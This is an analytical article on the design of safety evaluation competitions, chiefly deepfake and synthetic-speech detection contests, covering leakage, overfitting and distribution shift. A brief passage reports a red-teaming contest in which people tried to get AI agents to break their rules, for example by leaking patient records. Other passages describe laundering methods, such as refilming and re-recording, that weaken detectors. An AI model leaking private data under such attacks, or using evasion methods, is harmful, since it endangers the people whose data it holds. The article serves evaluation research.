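# Designing safety evaluation competitions for adaptive adversaries and distribution shift

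## What a safety evaluation competition is and what its score is meant to predict

A safety evaluation competition is a contest in which outside teams submit detectors, defences or attacks, and an organiser scores them all on a common test. A detector may be a program that tells synthetic voices from recorded ones. A defence may be a language model hardened against requests for malicious code, and an attack may be a message that gets the model to write the code anyway. Government agencies, companies and university groups run these contests to learn how well current methods work and to draw more people to a problem. Others use the results to make their own decisions. For example, a video platform that wants to buy a detector for deepfakes (videos, images or recordings in which a neural network imitates a real person) uses the ranking to judge how well the product will work on next month's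 uploads.

The format comes from machine learning, where it is called the Common Task Framework. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, list its parts: a stated problem, enrolled competitors, a public dataset to train on, and a scoring method that compares predictions with the answers to a hidden test. DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted it for machine translation in 1986. Its main attraction is that researchers don't evaluate their own methods, because those who choose both the data and the metric tend to overstate how well their method works without meaning to.

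### The parts of a contest

The organiser states the task, gathers the data, picks the metric and sets the rules. Competitors usually get training examples with the right answers, and the organiser keeps other examples back for the test. An early contest in detecting doctored photographs, the First IFS-TC Image Forensics Challenge, had little more than that. According to the call for entries, IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Play CSI with the IEEE SPS IFS TC* (2013), competitors trained on labelled pristine and forged images, then marked each image in a separate test set 0 for pristine or 1 for fake. In a further phase, they had to find the forged pixels.

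Most later contests split the test in two. During the contest, a leaderboard shows competitors' scores on a public test set. Scores on a private test set determine the final ranking. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) reports that the organisers of one 2026 deepfake contest gave feedback through a public leaderboard, then recomputed the final results on a hidden set of 200,000 images. The private set can include the public one. In *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) used a private set that contained the public set plus sources missing from it.

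Organisers make this split because every public score reveals a little about the test. A team that submits a hundred near-copies of one detector and keeps the best has partly selected for luck on those particular items. In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) expect competitors with repeated feedback to overfit the leaderboard soon, and they advise organisers to settle the ranking with a single submission on fresh data. Organisers also cap the number of submissions. The SAFE audio contest allowed five a day, and its video sequel, described in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026), allowed three.

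A ranking also needs enough test items to separate the entries. Escalante and colleagues' guide gives a rule of thumb of at least 100/E items, where E is the error rate the organiser expects of the winner. When E is small, the standard error of an error rate measured on N items is about √(E/N), so using 100/E items reduces it to a tenth of E. If the winner is expected to err on 10 per cent of items, the test needs 1,000 items and the standard error is about one percentage point, which makes it hard to separate two teams half a point apart.

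In 2013 the winners of the image forensics challenge received certificates and at least $1,000 towards a conference trip, while Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 offered $1 million in prizes. Escalante and colleagues cite an analysis of the contest platform Kaggle in which prizes had the strongest effect on participation, other things being equal. They also warn that large prizes attract people who exploit loopholes and keep quiet about them.

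### Submitting defences, attacks or both

In most forensic contests, competitors submit detectors and the organiser makes or collects the fakes. Each score measures how well a detector performed on that collection.

Competitors in a red-teaming contest attack a system to expose its failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran in March and April 2025 on the security company Gray Swan's platform. Almost 2,000 people tried to get AI agents (language models that act through tools, which were simulated in this contest) to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and human experts from the British and American AI safety institutes heard appeals. The result depends on who took part and how hard they tried, as well as on the agents.

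Both sides can also compete in turns. In *DFGC 2021*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2021) ran six one-week phases that alternated between making face-swap images and detecting them. In a creation week, each entry was a set of 1,000 fakes, which the organisers tested against the detectors from the previous detection leaderboard. In a detection week, they tested each detector on all the sets from the previous creation leaderboard. Forgers earned points for evading detection, for image quality and for likeness to the person they were imitating, so a team could not rely on adding heavy noise to its images. For the final ranking, the organisers rescored the last fakes against the last detectors. Peng and colleagues put creation before detection because, they argue, forgeries typically come first in the real world and detection follows. This order also meant that the forgers could not respond to the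 final detectors.

*DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the game with a more diverse set of videos. The *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) was a language-model version. Amazon funded five university teams to build automated attackers and five to build safe coding assistants, then set them against each other in a series of tournaments.

### Releasing the test or running the systems

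An organiser can either give teams the test items and collect their answers, or collect their systems and run them. NIST, the US standards institute, has done both. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* that NIST turned to releasing data because having to package a working system had kept outside teams away, and because teams that send only their answers don't have to worry about intellectual property.

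The drawback is that competitors who hold the test items can look at them. The FaceForensics++ benchmark of 2019 had 1,000 public test images, and Peng and colleagues note that a competitor could have labelled them by eye. The rules of NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* forbid inspecting the test items, but the organiser has no obvious way to detect it.

Sequestered data stay with the organiser, who runs the systems that competitors submit. In the SAFE contests the organisers also cut each submission off from the internet, so that it could not copy the test out or use an outside service. The organiser has to provide the computing time, and competitors have to work within the same hardware and time limits. Escalante and colleagues point out that such limits can exclude the methods people normally use, in which case the winner is not the state of the art. Their guide ranks protocols by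 how little competitors see. At the lowest level, competitors have everything except the test answers and submit predictions. At higher levels they submit a trained model, then code that the organiser both trains and tests. At the highest level they see only a starting kit and sample data, and their code has to learn the task on the organiser's machines.

It is less clear how much the choice between open and sequestered evaluation affects the score. Guan and colleagues found results only slightly higher in open evaluations than in the matching sequestered ones, as long as training and test data came from the same distribution. In a red-teaming contest, the organiser sequesters the target instead. In Gray Swan's contest, for example, competitors typed their attacks to anonymous agents through a web page.

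### What the numbers mean

A detector can miss a fake or flag a genuine item, so one number rarely describes its accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items it flags. The leading entry on unprocessed speech in the SAFE audio contest flagged 79% of synthetic clips and 5% of real ones, giving a TPR of 0.79 and an FPR of 0.05.

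Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR. For the same entry, it is (0.79 + 0.95)/2 = 0.87. A program that calls everything fake gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the mix of items. Its plain accuracy depends on the mix, and would be 84 per cent on a test with 84 fakes in every 100 items.

Many detectors output a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an item counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. For example, if two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine images score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs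 of a fake and a genuine image, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUC isn't calculated at a single threshold, the user of a detector with a high AUC still has to find a threshold that works. Alongside the AUC, NIST publishes the share of fakes caught when the false positive rate is 5 per cent.

Log loss penalises misplaced confidence. The system gives each item a probability p of being fake, and the penalty is −ln p if the item is fake and −ln(1 − p) if it is genuine. Log loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. For an answer of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the item is fake and 2.30 if it is genuine. A system that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69, which Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) treat as random performance in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*.

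The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the target do something it should not do. In the Gray Swan contest, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. The rate depends on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* defines it per user session rather than per attempt, which gives an average of 12.7 per cent.

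### From a score to a prediction

People who use a competition's ranking assume that a detector that scored 0.87 on the test will score about 0.87 in deployment. This assumption is sound if the deployment material resembles the test, neither the competitors nor their systems knew anything about the test beforehand, and nobody changes tactics because of the detector once it is deployed.

A score can fail to predict later performance because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it is used on later. The 2026 ImageCLEF deepfake contest had one track for making fakes and one for detecting them. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that one team's detector had an accuracy of 0.994 on the organisers' fakes and 0.882 on other participants' fakes, an increase from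 about 6 to 118 errors per 1,000 fakes.

Test leakage undermines the second premise. Leakage is any route by which information about the test items or their scoring reaches a competitor or a tested model. Guan and colleagues describe a team whose detector had an AUC of 0.81 on a NIST image test. After NIST released the answers, the team trained on them and scored 0.99 on the same images. Nobody cheated, and Guan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the size and quality of the new training data. But when a system is tested on images it has already learned, better detection cannot be distinguished from memory, so the 0.99 cannot be used to predict performance on new images.

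The remaining premise fails against an adaptive adversary, an attacker who designs the attack with knowledge of, or access to, the defence it targets. In DFGC 2021, the median detection score on the leaderboard fell from 0.85 to 0.68 to 0.60 over the three detection weeks. The field also grew from 15 leaderboard entries to 28, so the fakes may not explain the whole drop. Still, the organisers saw many forgers add adversarial noise, which consists of small pixel changes computed to mislead a detector. The best entries in the three weeks scored 0.98, 0.85 and 0.94.

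It is hard to tell from a result whether distribution shift or deliberate evasion caused a failure. The ImageCLEF team thought distribution shift was the most plausible reason for its drop in performance, but could not rule out that other participants had processed their images to evade detection. The distinction matters because more varied test data would help against distribution shift but do little against evasion.

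### Why media forensics is a good place to look

Media forensics, the detection of fake or altered images, video and sound, has held open contests since 2013 against a target that keeps changing. Guan and colleagues contrast it with face and fingerprint recognition, where the target is fixed and performance can improve steadily. A forensic detector that has learned known tricks, such as splicing and cloning, may do no better than guessing when a new editing tool appears. Forgers also learn from detectors after enough exposure to them. DARPA started its forensics programme, MediFor, in 2016 to level a playing field that, in the words of DARPA's *Media Forensics*, "currently favors the manipulator". Media forensics also has the practical advantage that an organiser who made a fake knows it is one, whereas deciding whether an agent breached a policy may require a judge and an appeal.

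According to NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* overview, its yearly evaluations served the teams in DARPA's programme from 2017 to 2020, and it opened a series to everyone only in 2020. That series, OpenMFC, has finished; the last submission deadline on its schedule was in October 2023. Britain also has a government contest, which ACE's *Unmasking deception join the deepfake detection challenge* (2024) announced, and techUK's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* gives the dates of its next phase. The image-processing workshop NTIRE held two contests in 2026. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) covers one, which used over 250,000 images and had more than 500 registered participants. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026) report on the other in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*.

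| Date | Programme or contest |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | First IFS-TC Image Forensics Challenge |
| 2016 | DARPA MediFor; NIST Nimble Challenge kickoff data |
| 2017 | NIST Nimble Challenge |
| 2018–2020 | NIST Media Forensics Challenge (yearly) |
| 2019 | FaceForensics++ benchmark |
| 2020 | Deepfake Detection Challenge |
| 2020 | DARPA SemaFor, successor to MediFor |
| 2020–2023 | NIST OpenMFC |
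| 2021 | DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC) |
| 2022 | Second DeepFake Game Competition |
| April 2024 | UK Deepfake Detection Challenge |
| 2025 | SAFE challenges on synthetic audio and synthetic video |
| January 2026 | UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge |
| 2026 | NTIRE challenges on AI-generated images and on deepfakes |
| 2026 | ImageCLEF Deepfake Task |
| 2026 | Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge |

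## The generalisation gap in the Deepfake Detection Challenge

The generalisation gap is the fall in a system's score from familiar test data to unfamiliar test data. Facebook (now Meta) ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019 and 2020 with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the Partnership on AI. The challenge is a good case to study because its organisers published separate scores for video they had made themselves and video they had found on the internet.

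### Why a score falls

One cause of the gap is adaptive overfitting, in which repeated scoring on a public test favours detectors that did well on it by luck. A new test may also be harder for any detector, for example because heavy compression has removed most traces of forgery. Or the new material may contain plenty of traces, but different ones from those the detector learned to look for.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which retested image classifiers on a fresh set of photographs, sets out the arithmetic. Let T be the old test set and P the population it came from, and let T′ and P′ be the new test set and its population. If A is the accuracy of one system, then

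A(T) − A(T′) = [A(T) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(P′)] + [A(P′) − A(T′)]

Adaptive overfitting inflates the first bracket, which the paper calls the adaptivity gap. The second, the distribution gap, is the effect of moving to a new population. The third is sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 items, a 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. (The paper uses "generalization gap" for this last term alone, whereas people who write about deepfakes usually mean the whole fall.)

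The distribution gap still combines two effects, because the new material may be both harder to classify and different from the training material. To separate them, a researcher can train a second detector on the new material. Suppose a detector trained on phone recordings gets 95 per cent of phone recordings right but only 70 per cent of television clips. If a second detector, trained on television clips, gets 95 per cent of them right, the television clips are no harder, and the whole 25-point gap came from the difference between the two kinds of video. If it gets only 80 per cent right, hardness accounts for 15 points and difference for 10.

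*Harder or Different?* (2024) split the gap this way for synthetic speech. It measured performance by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine clips. The gap between speech from a 2019 contest and recordings from the internet was 31 to 78 per cent, all of it due to difference. Even on a test with added compression and encoding, which one would expect to be harder, hardness contributed to the gap only for the smallest of the four models.

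### What Facebook put into each set

Dolhansky and colleagues, who built the challenge's dataset, filmed 3,426 paid actors indoors and outdoors without professional lighting, and used 960 of them. They made most of the fakes with an autoencoder, because most public deepfakes came from off-the-shelf software of that type. A face-swap autoencoder has one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of the two people. The encoder learns what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns one person's features. To make the swap, the software encodes one person's frames and reconstructs them with the other person's decoder.

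The training set also contained fakes from a morphing method, which warps one face to fit another, and from two neural generators, Neural Talking Heads and FSGAN. The sets differed as follows.

| | Training | Public test | Private test, challenge-made half | Private test, organic half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| People | 486 actors | 214 new actors | 260 new actors | People in internet videos |
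| Generators | Four methods | The same, plus StyleGAN | The four from training | Whatever the makers used |
| Distortions | None | On about 79% of clips | Public-set types plus new ones | New types in the private set |

The distortions included blur, noise, lower resolution, changed frame rates, and text or faces moving across the picture. The private set added greyscale, a dog mask, a flower-crown filter and more overlays. One overlay was the logo of a YouTube deepfake channel, which the organisers put only on genuine clips to catch models trained on YouTube videos against the rules. The private set also included makeup tutorials and paintings, which the organisers expected to be difficult for detectors.

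The organisers introduced only one new generator, StyleGAN, and it appeared in the public set but not the private one. The challenge-made half of the private set was therefore new only in its actors and some of its distortions. Unknown generators appeared only in the organic half.

The share of fakes also changed, from 84 per cent in training to 50 per cent in both tests. The organisers ranked entries by log loss. On a balanced test, a program that answered 0.84 for every clip would have a log loss of 1.00, against 0.69 for one that answered 0.5. Some competitors corrected for this. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, for example, added genuine faces from another collection to balance their training data (*DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*).

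### The headline figures

The contest ran from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 2,114 entrants, which Dolhansky and colleagues call teams, and 35,109 models. Packt's *Introducing the competition* reports 2,265 teams, 8,951 submissions and a first prize of $500,000. According to Meta AI's announcement, the top model scored 82.56 per cent on the public set, and the top model on the private set scored 65.18 per cent.

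These figures come from different models. Selim Seferbekov's winning entry had ranked fourth on the public set, so the 17-point difference does not measure any single detector's drop in performance.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The announcement of 12 June gives them as accuracy, but Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), dated 25 June, gives the same two numbers as average precision. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are fake, and average precision averages it over all thresholds, from the strictest to the one that catches every fake. A detector with 65 per cent average precision could have quite a different accuracy.

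The 65.18 per cent figure for Seferbekov's model is hard to read as plain accuracy over the whole private set. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay re-ran the five winning models on the challenge-made half, and each classified between 90 and 94 per cent of clips correctly. Seferbekov's model scored 92.68 per cent, so an accuracy of 65.18 per cent on the full set would mean it classified only about 38 per cent of the organic clips correctly, well below chance. The figure is also hard to read as average precision, because Dolhansky and colleagues report that the best models reached 0.753 on the organic half alone, and adding the easier half should raise that.

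Another explanation, and probably the right one, is that the 65.18 per cent is the winning log loss converted to a probability. Seferbekov's log loss on the private set was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the right answers. If the public figure was calculated the same way, 82.56 per cent corresponds to a log loss of 0.192.

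The ambiguity has affected later accounts of the result. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* reported that the winning software was right just 65 per cent of the time. Trabelsi and colleagues, despite their own measurements, attribute both percentages to the winning model and treat 65 per cent as its accuracy on internet videos.

### Where the drop came from

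Dolhansky and colleagues report log losses for each half of the private set, which allows a cleaner comparison of the same model's performance on different data. As a baseline, answering 0.5 every time gives a log loss of 0.693.

| Final place | Team | Public rank | Whole private set | Challenge-made half | Organic half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
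| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 6 | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Seferbekov's model received a penalty 71 per cent lower than constant guessing would have on challenge-made video, but 5 per cent lower on organic video. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the challenge-made half but did slightly worse than constant guessing on the organic half.

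Two of the teams also published their public scores, so their models can be compared across the two tests. Zhao, Cui and Zhou, who entered as WM, report that the same submission had a loss of 0.287 on the public set and 0.428 on the private set, a rise of about 0.14. Their model did better on the private set's challenge-made clips (0.179) than on the public set. Each type of clip makes up about half of the private score, so the challenge-made clips lowered the loss by about 0.05 and the organic clips raised it by about 0.20. The Medics' notes on their code, *DFDC*, report a public loss of 0.253 for their ensemble of several models. The ensemble also did better on the private set's challenge-made clips than on the public set, and much worse on the organic clips.

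These comparisons count against adaptive overfitting as the main cause. A model that owed its public score mostly to luck with those 4,000 clips should have done worse on new clips made in much the same way. Competitors did have an opportunity to overfit. A copy of Seferbekov's notes, hosted on Ecosyste.ms, describes a rule for combining the predictions from 32 frames of each video, which improved one model's public score from 0.25 to 0.22. Seferbekov kept the rule and dropped more complex ideas that did less well on the leaderboard. The scores could still hide some overfitting, because StyleGAN may have made the public set harder than the half of the private set that was made for the challenge.

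The extra distortions in the private set may have worsened scores, but they alone can't explain scores close to 0.69 on the organic half. The challenge-made half contained new distortions too, and the five winners scored between 0.170 and 0.216 on it. Konstantin Simonchik of the biometrics company ID R&D, who came sixth, favoured added difficulty as the explanation. He told Biometric Update in *Deepfake challenge results show industry leaders are ready to protect public* that the organisers had altered the private clips in ways unknown to competitors, and he expected current detectors to do much better in practice. The organisers did say that they had made the private set harder.

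The amount of damage to a picture also did not reliably predict how hard it was to classify. Among the overlays, the flower crown, which covers part of the forehead, gave the worst log loss, while the dog mask, which covers the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones. Flips, blur and rotation were also easy, probably because many teams had used the same changes in training.

### What happened to the ranking

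The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public set. Seferbekov took first place after Kaggle, the host platform, disqualified the entry leading the private leaderboard. *Kaggle DFDC Failure* criticises that decision. Rankings could be more stable further down. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias lost only one place when their log loss rose from 0.44 to 0.56, because most other entries got worse as well.

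Small margins are enough to explain some of the movement at the top of the leaderboard. First and second place were 0.00044 apart in log loss. On a test of 10,000 clips, giving a single fake a 0.01 probability of being fake instead of 0.99 raises the log loss by 0.00046, so one clip could have decided who won the half-million-dollar first prize.

Dolhansky and colleagues found that teams with good public scores tended to have good private scores, and that performance on challenge-made video correlated with performance on organic video. They take the second correlation as evidence that learning from their dataset carries over to the real world, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because around 40 per cent of the submissions did no better than guessing. Some correlation would appear simply because working detectors beat broken ones on both kinds of video.

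Among the five winners, however, better results on the challenge-made half tended to go with worse results on the organic half. NTechLab was first on the challenge-made half and last on the organic half, while Seferbekov went from fourth to first. Selection explains some of this, because an entry that was weak on one half had to be strong on the other to finish in the top five. Still, a buyer could not have used the challenge-made scores to pick the best of the leading systems for internet video.

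### Two readings of the same scores

The organisers, Dolhansky and colleagues, say in their paper that a detector trained only on the challenge's data can generalise to real deepfakes, citing an AUC of 0.734 for the best models on organic video. They also call detection an unsolved problem, and Meta AI stressed in its announcement that no entrant reached 70 per cent accuracy on the private set.

Both conclusions follow from the results, because AUC and log loss measure different things. An AUC of 0.734 means that a detector ranks the fake video above the real one in about 73 of 100 pairs, which is clearly better than chance. Log loss also depends on whether the detector's confidence is justified. A detector that is right three times out of four, and always 90 per cent confident, has a log loss of 0.655, close to Seferbekov's 0.661 on organic video. If it gave the same answers with 75 per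 cent confidence, its log loss would fall to 0.562.

This pattern also shows up in another test by Trabelsi and colleagues, who ran the five models on 2,000 videos from FaceForensics++, a benchmark from outside the challenge. Half the videos were fake. Seferbekov's model classified 75 per cent of them correctly, but its log loss was 0.680, barely better than giving every video a 50 per cent chance of being fake. So a log loss near 0.69 doesn't show that a detector has learned nothing. Some of the loss on the organic half may have come from overconfidence, which recalibration could reduce without making the models better at telling fakes from genuine clips.

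Recalibration would not have closed the whole gap, though. Peng and colleagues report that the first two models had AUCs of 0.984 and 0.985 on the challenge-made half, but 0.717 and 0.724 on the organic half. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the models were worse at telling fakes from genuine clips on the organic half, as well as less well calibrated.

An AUC of about 0.73 is more useful for some tasks than others. When the threshold for Seferbekov's model was strict enough to catch only a tenth of the organic fakes, 98 per cent of the flagged clips were fake. At a threshold that caught nine tenths of them, the figure fell to 54 per cent. An analyst who wants a few strong leads could use the stricter threshold. A platform that wants to catch most fakes would need the looser one, and would get far more false alarms than the test suggests, because deepfakes are much rarer among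 ordinary uploads. The organisers proposed a weighted precision to allow for this.

The detectors therefore generalise in the limited sense that what they learned helped them rank internet videos better than chance. That result doesn't justify treating their scores as probabilities, or expecting them to be as accurate on internet videos as they were on videos made for the challenge.

### What the design could not separate

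The organic half differed from the challenge-made half in its people, cameras, subject matter, generator, and history of compression and editing. The published scores show the total drop in performance, but not how much each difference contributed or whether the organic videos were harder or only different.

One possible cause of the gap is the way Facebook made its fakes. Each method produced a 256-by-256-pixel face, which the organisers then blended into the original frame with a common procedure. A detector could learn the traces of that blending and do well on every clip made for the challenge, whichever method had produced the face, but it would lose this advantage on videos that someone else had blended. The scores fit this explanation, but they fit others equally well, such as heavier compression of internet videos or more careful work by people who make one deepfake at a time.

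Performance does not always fall so far on video from a new source. On Celeb-DF, a collection of face swaps made outside the challenge, Peng and colleagues report AUCs of 0.904 and 0.950 for the same two models, far above their results on organic video. On the FaceForensics++ videos, the five models' accuracy ranged from 71 to 92 per cent. The fourth-placed team's model did best, scoring about as well there as on challenge-made video. Trabelsi and colleagues left that model out of their further tests on those videos to avoid a possible bias. The order of the five had changed again, so even a ranking on one unfamiliar dataset may do little to predict the ranking on the next.

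*KoDF* (2021), which introduced a large set of Korean deepfakes, tested whether a better training set would solve the problem. It trained the challenge's winning model on FaceForensics++, Facebook's data, the Korean data and combinations of them. No single dataset produced a detector that adapted well to the others. This suggests that differences between datasets are a cause of the gap, since a detector that has trouble with another dataset may do well on it after training on it. The test doesn't show whether this is true of Facebook's organic clips, because they were not among the training sets.

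The organisers could have trained a detector on some of the organic clips and tested it on the rest, to separate how hard the clips were to classify from how much they differed from the training data. They could also have applied their own generators to internet footage, to change the source while keeping the generator fixed, or passed undistorted challenge-made clips through a video platform, to isolate the effect of its compression.

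Outsiders can't easily make these comparisons now. The winning teams published their code after three universities had stress-tested the models, but Facebook released only the half of the private test set that was made for the challenge. Researchers still use the dataset to test detectors trained on other data. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), for example, trains on FaceForensics++ and reports good results on the challenge's data. The public test set doesn't include the organic videos that the 2020 winners struggled with.

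## Test sets that build in distribution shift

The organic clips in Facebook's test differed from its own clips in so many ways at once that nobody could tell which difference hurt the detectors. An organiser can avoid this problem by changing one feature of the test material at a time and publishing a score for each change. Later contests have mainly used four changes:

- fakes from generators that the competitors' training data or feedback did not cover
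- genuine material from new sources, such as dashcams or old radio recordings
- ordinary processing, such as the compression a file goes through when somebody shares it
- laundering, which means processing fake media to weaken the traces a detector relies on

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 fakes from a familiar generator and 75 of 100 from a new one. If the organiser used the same prompts and file format for both, the new generator accounts for the 15 extra misses, apart from sampling error. If the organiser compressed only the new fakes, compression may have caused some of the extra misses.

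Whether an "unseen" generator is new to the detectors depends on who supplies the training data. If the organiser supplies all of it, a generator left out of it is new to every detector. When teams bring their own data, as in the SAFE contests, the organiser can only withhold feedback, and a team may have trained on a held-out generator without knowing that it was in the test.

### Three versions of the fakes in SAFE audio

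For the 2025 SAFE audio contest, Trapeznikov and colleagues collected real speech in six languages from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, digitised cassettes and Japanese shortwave radio. They took 200 clips from each source and made another 200 with each of 13 speech generators. They set the difficulty using two detectors from DARPA's SemaFor programme, both of which had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on the unprocessed clips.

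The contest's three tasks used the same genuine speech and differed only in the fakes. In Task 1 the organisers left the fakes unaltered. In Task 2 they applied 18 kinds of processing, such as MP3 compression, resampling and a simulated phone line. In Task 3 they laundered the fakes in four ways: adding noise recorded in a car, adding reverberation, playing the clip through a loudspeaker and re-recording it, and combining all three.

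The organisers supplied no training data and ran every submission offline on hidden test data. The leaderboard showed a separate score for each source and generator in the public set, with the names withheld. A team could see that its detector did badly on one source without learning that the source was a collection of Arabic speech.

A team from the Politecnico di Milano came first in all three tasks.

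| Task | Fake speech | Fakes caught | Genuine clips passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unprocessed | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Processed | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Laundered | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Nearly all of the fall came from missed fakes, as expected, since the genuine clips stayed the same. On its own, re-recording from a loudspeaker lowered the team's balanced accuracy to 0.62. The organisers chose the laundering methods that hurt existing detectors most, so 0.66 is the result for a deliberately difficult selection, not for the average trick a forger might try. They did not tailor the laundering to any competitor's detector.

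In Task 1, the winner's balanced accuracy averaged about 0.91 on the seven generators in the public set and about 0.82 on the six held-out generators. (The paper's tables differ on whether Cartesia or Seamless was public, but the averages hardly change either way.) Trapeznikov and colleagues did not consider the difference drastic, and suggested that either the detectors generalise or the teams had trained on some of the held-out generators.

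Detectors also failed badly on some genuine speech, and an average over 21 sources hides such failures. The winner's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the Arabic recordings and about 0.9 on most other sources. The organisers calculated these figures with the team's overall true positive rate of 0.79, so the detector must have classified only about 45 per cent of the genuine Arabic clips correctly. The same calculation gives about 2 per cent for the Purdue University team, whose detector therefore labelled nearly all of these clips as fake.

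The final scores also depended on feedback. The winner's balanced accuracy on Task 1 rose from 0.52 with its first submission to 0.87 with its last, and no team started above 0.65. Trapeznikov and colleagues treat the low starting scores as a sign that detectors generalise poorly, though some early entries may have been trial runs. A company that installs a detector usually has no leaderboard showing which sources the detector gets wrong.

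### Processing the genuine material too

Because SAFE audio processed only the fakes, a detector could have caught some of them by recognising the processing. This may have happened with neural codecs, which are compression programs built from neural networks. The winner's balanced accuracy was 0.95 on fakes passed through one such codec, FocalCodec, and 0.87 on unprocessed fakes. Trapeznikov and colleagues think accuracy rose because neural codecs resemble the decoders inside speech generators. If so, genuine speech passed through the codec might also look fake, but the contest had no such clips.

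ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of a long-running contest in detecting synthetic speech, put genuine as well as fake speech through a neural codec called Encodec. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that detectors performed worse on Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, than on any other kind of compression in the test. In SAFE audio, by contrast, the winner scored 0.92 on fakes that had passed through Encodec, higher than on unprocessed fakes. The contests differed in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if detectors rely partly on traces of the codec.

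Accidental differences between real and fake items cause the same problem. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues) reports that the winning team noticed that the genuine training images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones 75. A detector could have separated them by compression alone, so the team recompressed its training images at random qualities. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), on a contest to detect fake speech, reports that results on hidden data confirmed that stretches without speech can play a role in detection.

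The SAFE video contest fixed this flaw in the audio design. Trapeznikov and colleagues applied 14 kinds of processing to each of 78 synthetic and 84 genuine videos, so the content was the same in every condition. The mean AUC of the top five teams was 0.88 on unprocessed videos. It fell to between 0.77 and 0.79 after recompression with common video formats and to 0.72 after the organisers added noise, though most of the processing hardly changed how the videos looked.

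The largest fall came when the organisers played videos on a screen and filmed them with another camera. The mean AUC dropped to 0.62, and one team's detector scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. The organisers had expected refilming to make fakes look genuine. Because they refilmed genuine videos as well as fakes, they could see that it also raised the false alarm rate, with detectors classifying more of the genuine videos as fake.

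### Held-out generators in SAFE video

SAFE video used 13 generators and 21 sources of genuine video. To stop detectors from relying on subject matter, the organisers gave ten of the generators the same 100 frames and descriptions, taken from genuine videos. The top five teams had a mean AUC of 0.94 on the public set, which included six of the generators, and 0.84 on the seven held-out generators.

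| Held-out generator | What it makes | Mean AUC, top teams | AUC of team DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | Video from an image and text | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Cosmos-Drive-Dreams | Driving scenes | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Vidu 2.0 | Video from an image and text | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Video-01 | Video from an image and text | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Hunyuan-Avatar | Talking people, driven by audio | 0.79 | 0.62 |
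| Seedance 1 Pro | Video from an image and text | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| PhysicalAI | Simulated indoor workplaces | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Several differences besides the new generators could have contributed to the 0.10 gap. The driving scenes, talking people and workplaces did not come from the 100 matched frames, so their content differed as well. The four generators that did use the matched frames averaged 0.86, which still leaves a gap of 0.08. Teams had also received 90 days of feedback on the public generators, and the held-out ones may have been harder. The organisers could have separated these explanations by assigning generators to the two sets at random, or by testing a detector that nobody had tuned on the leaderboard.

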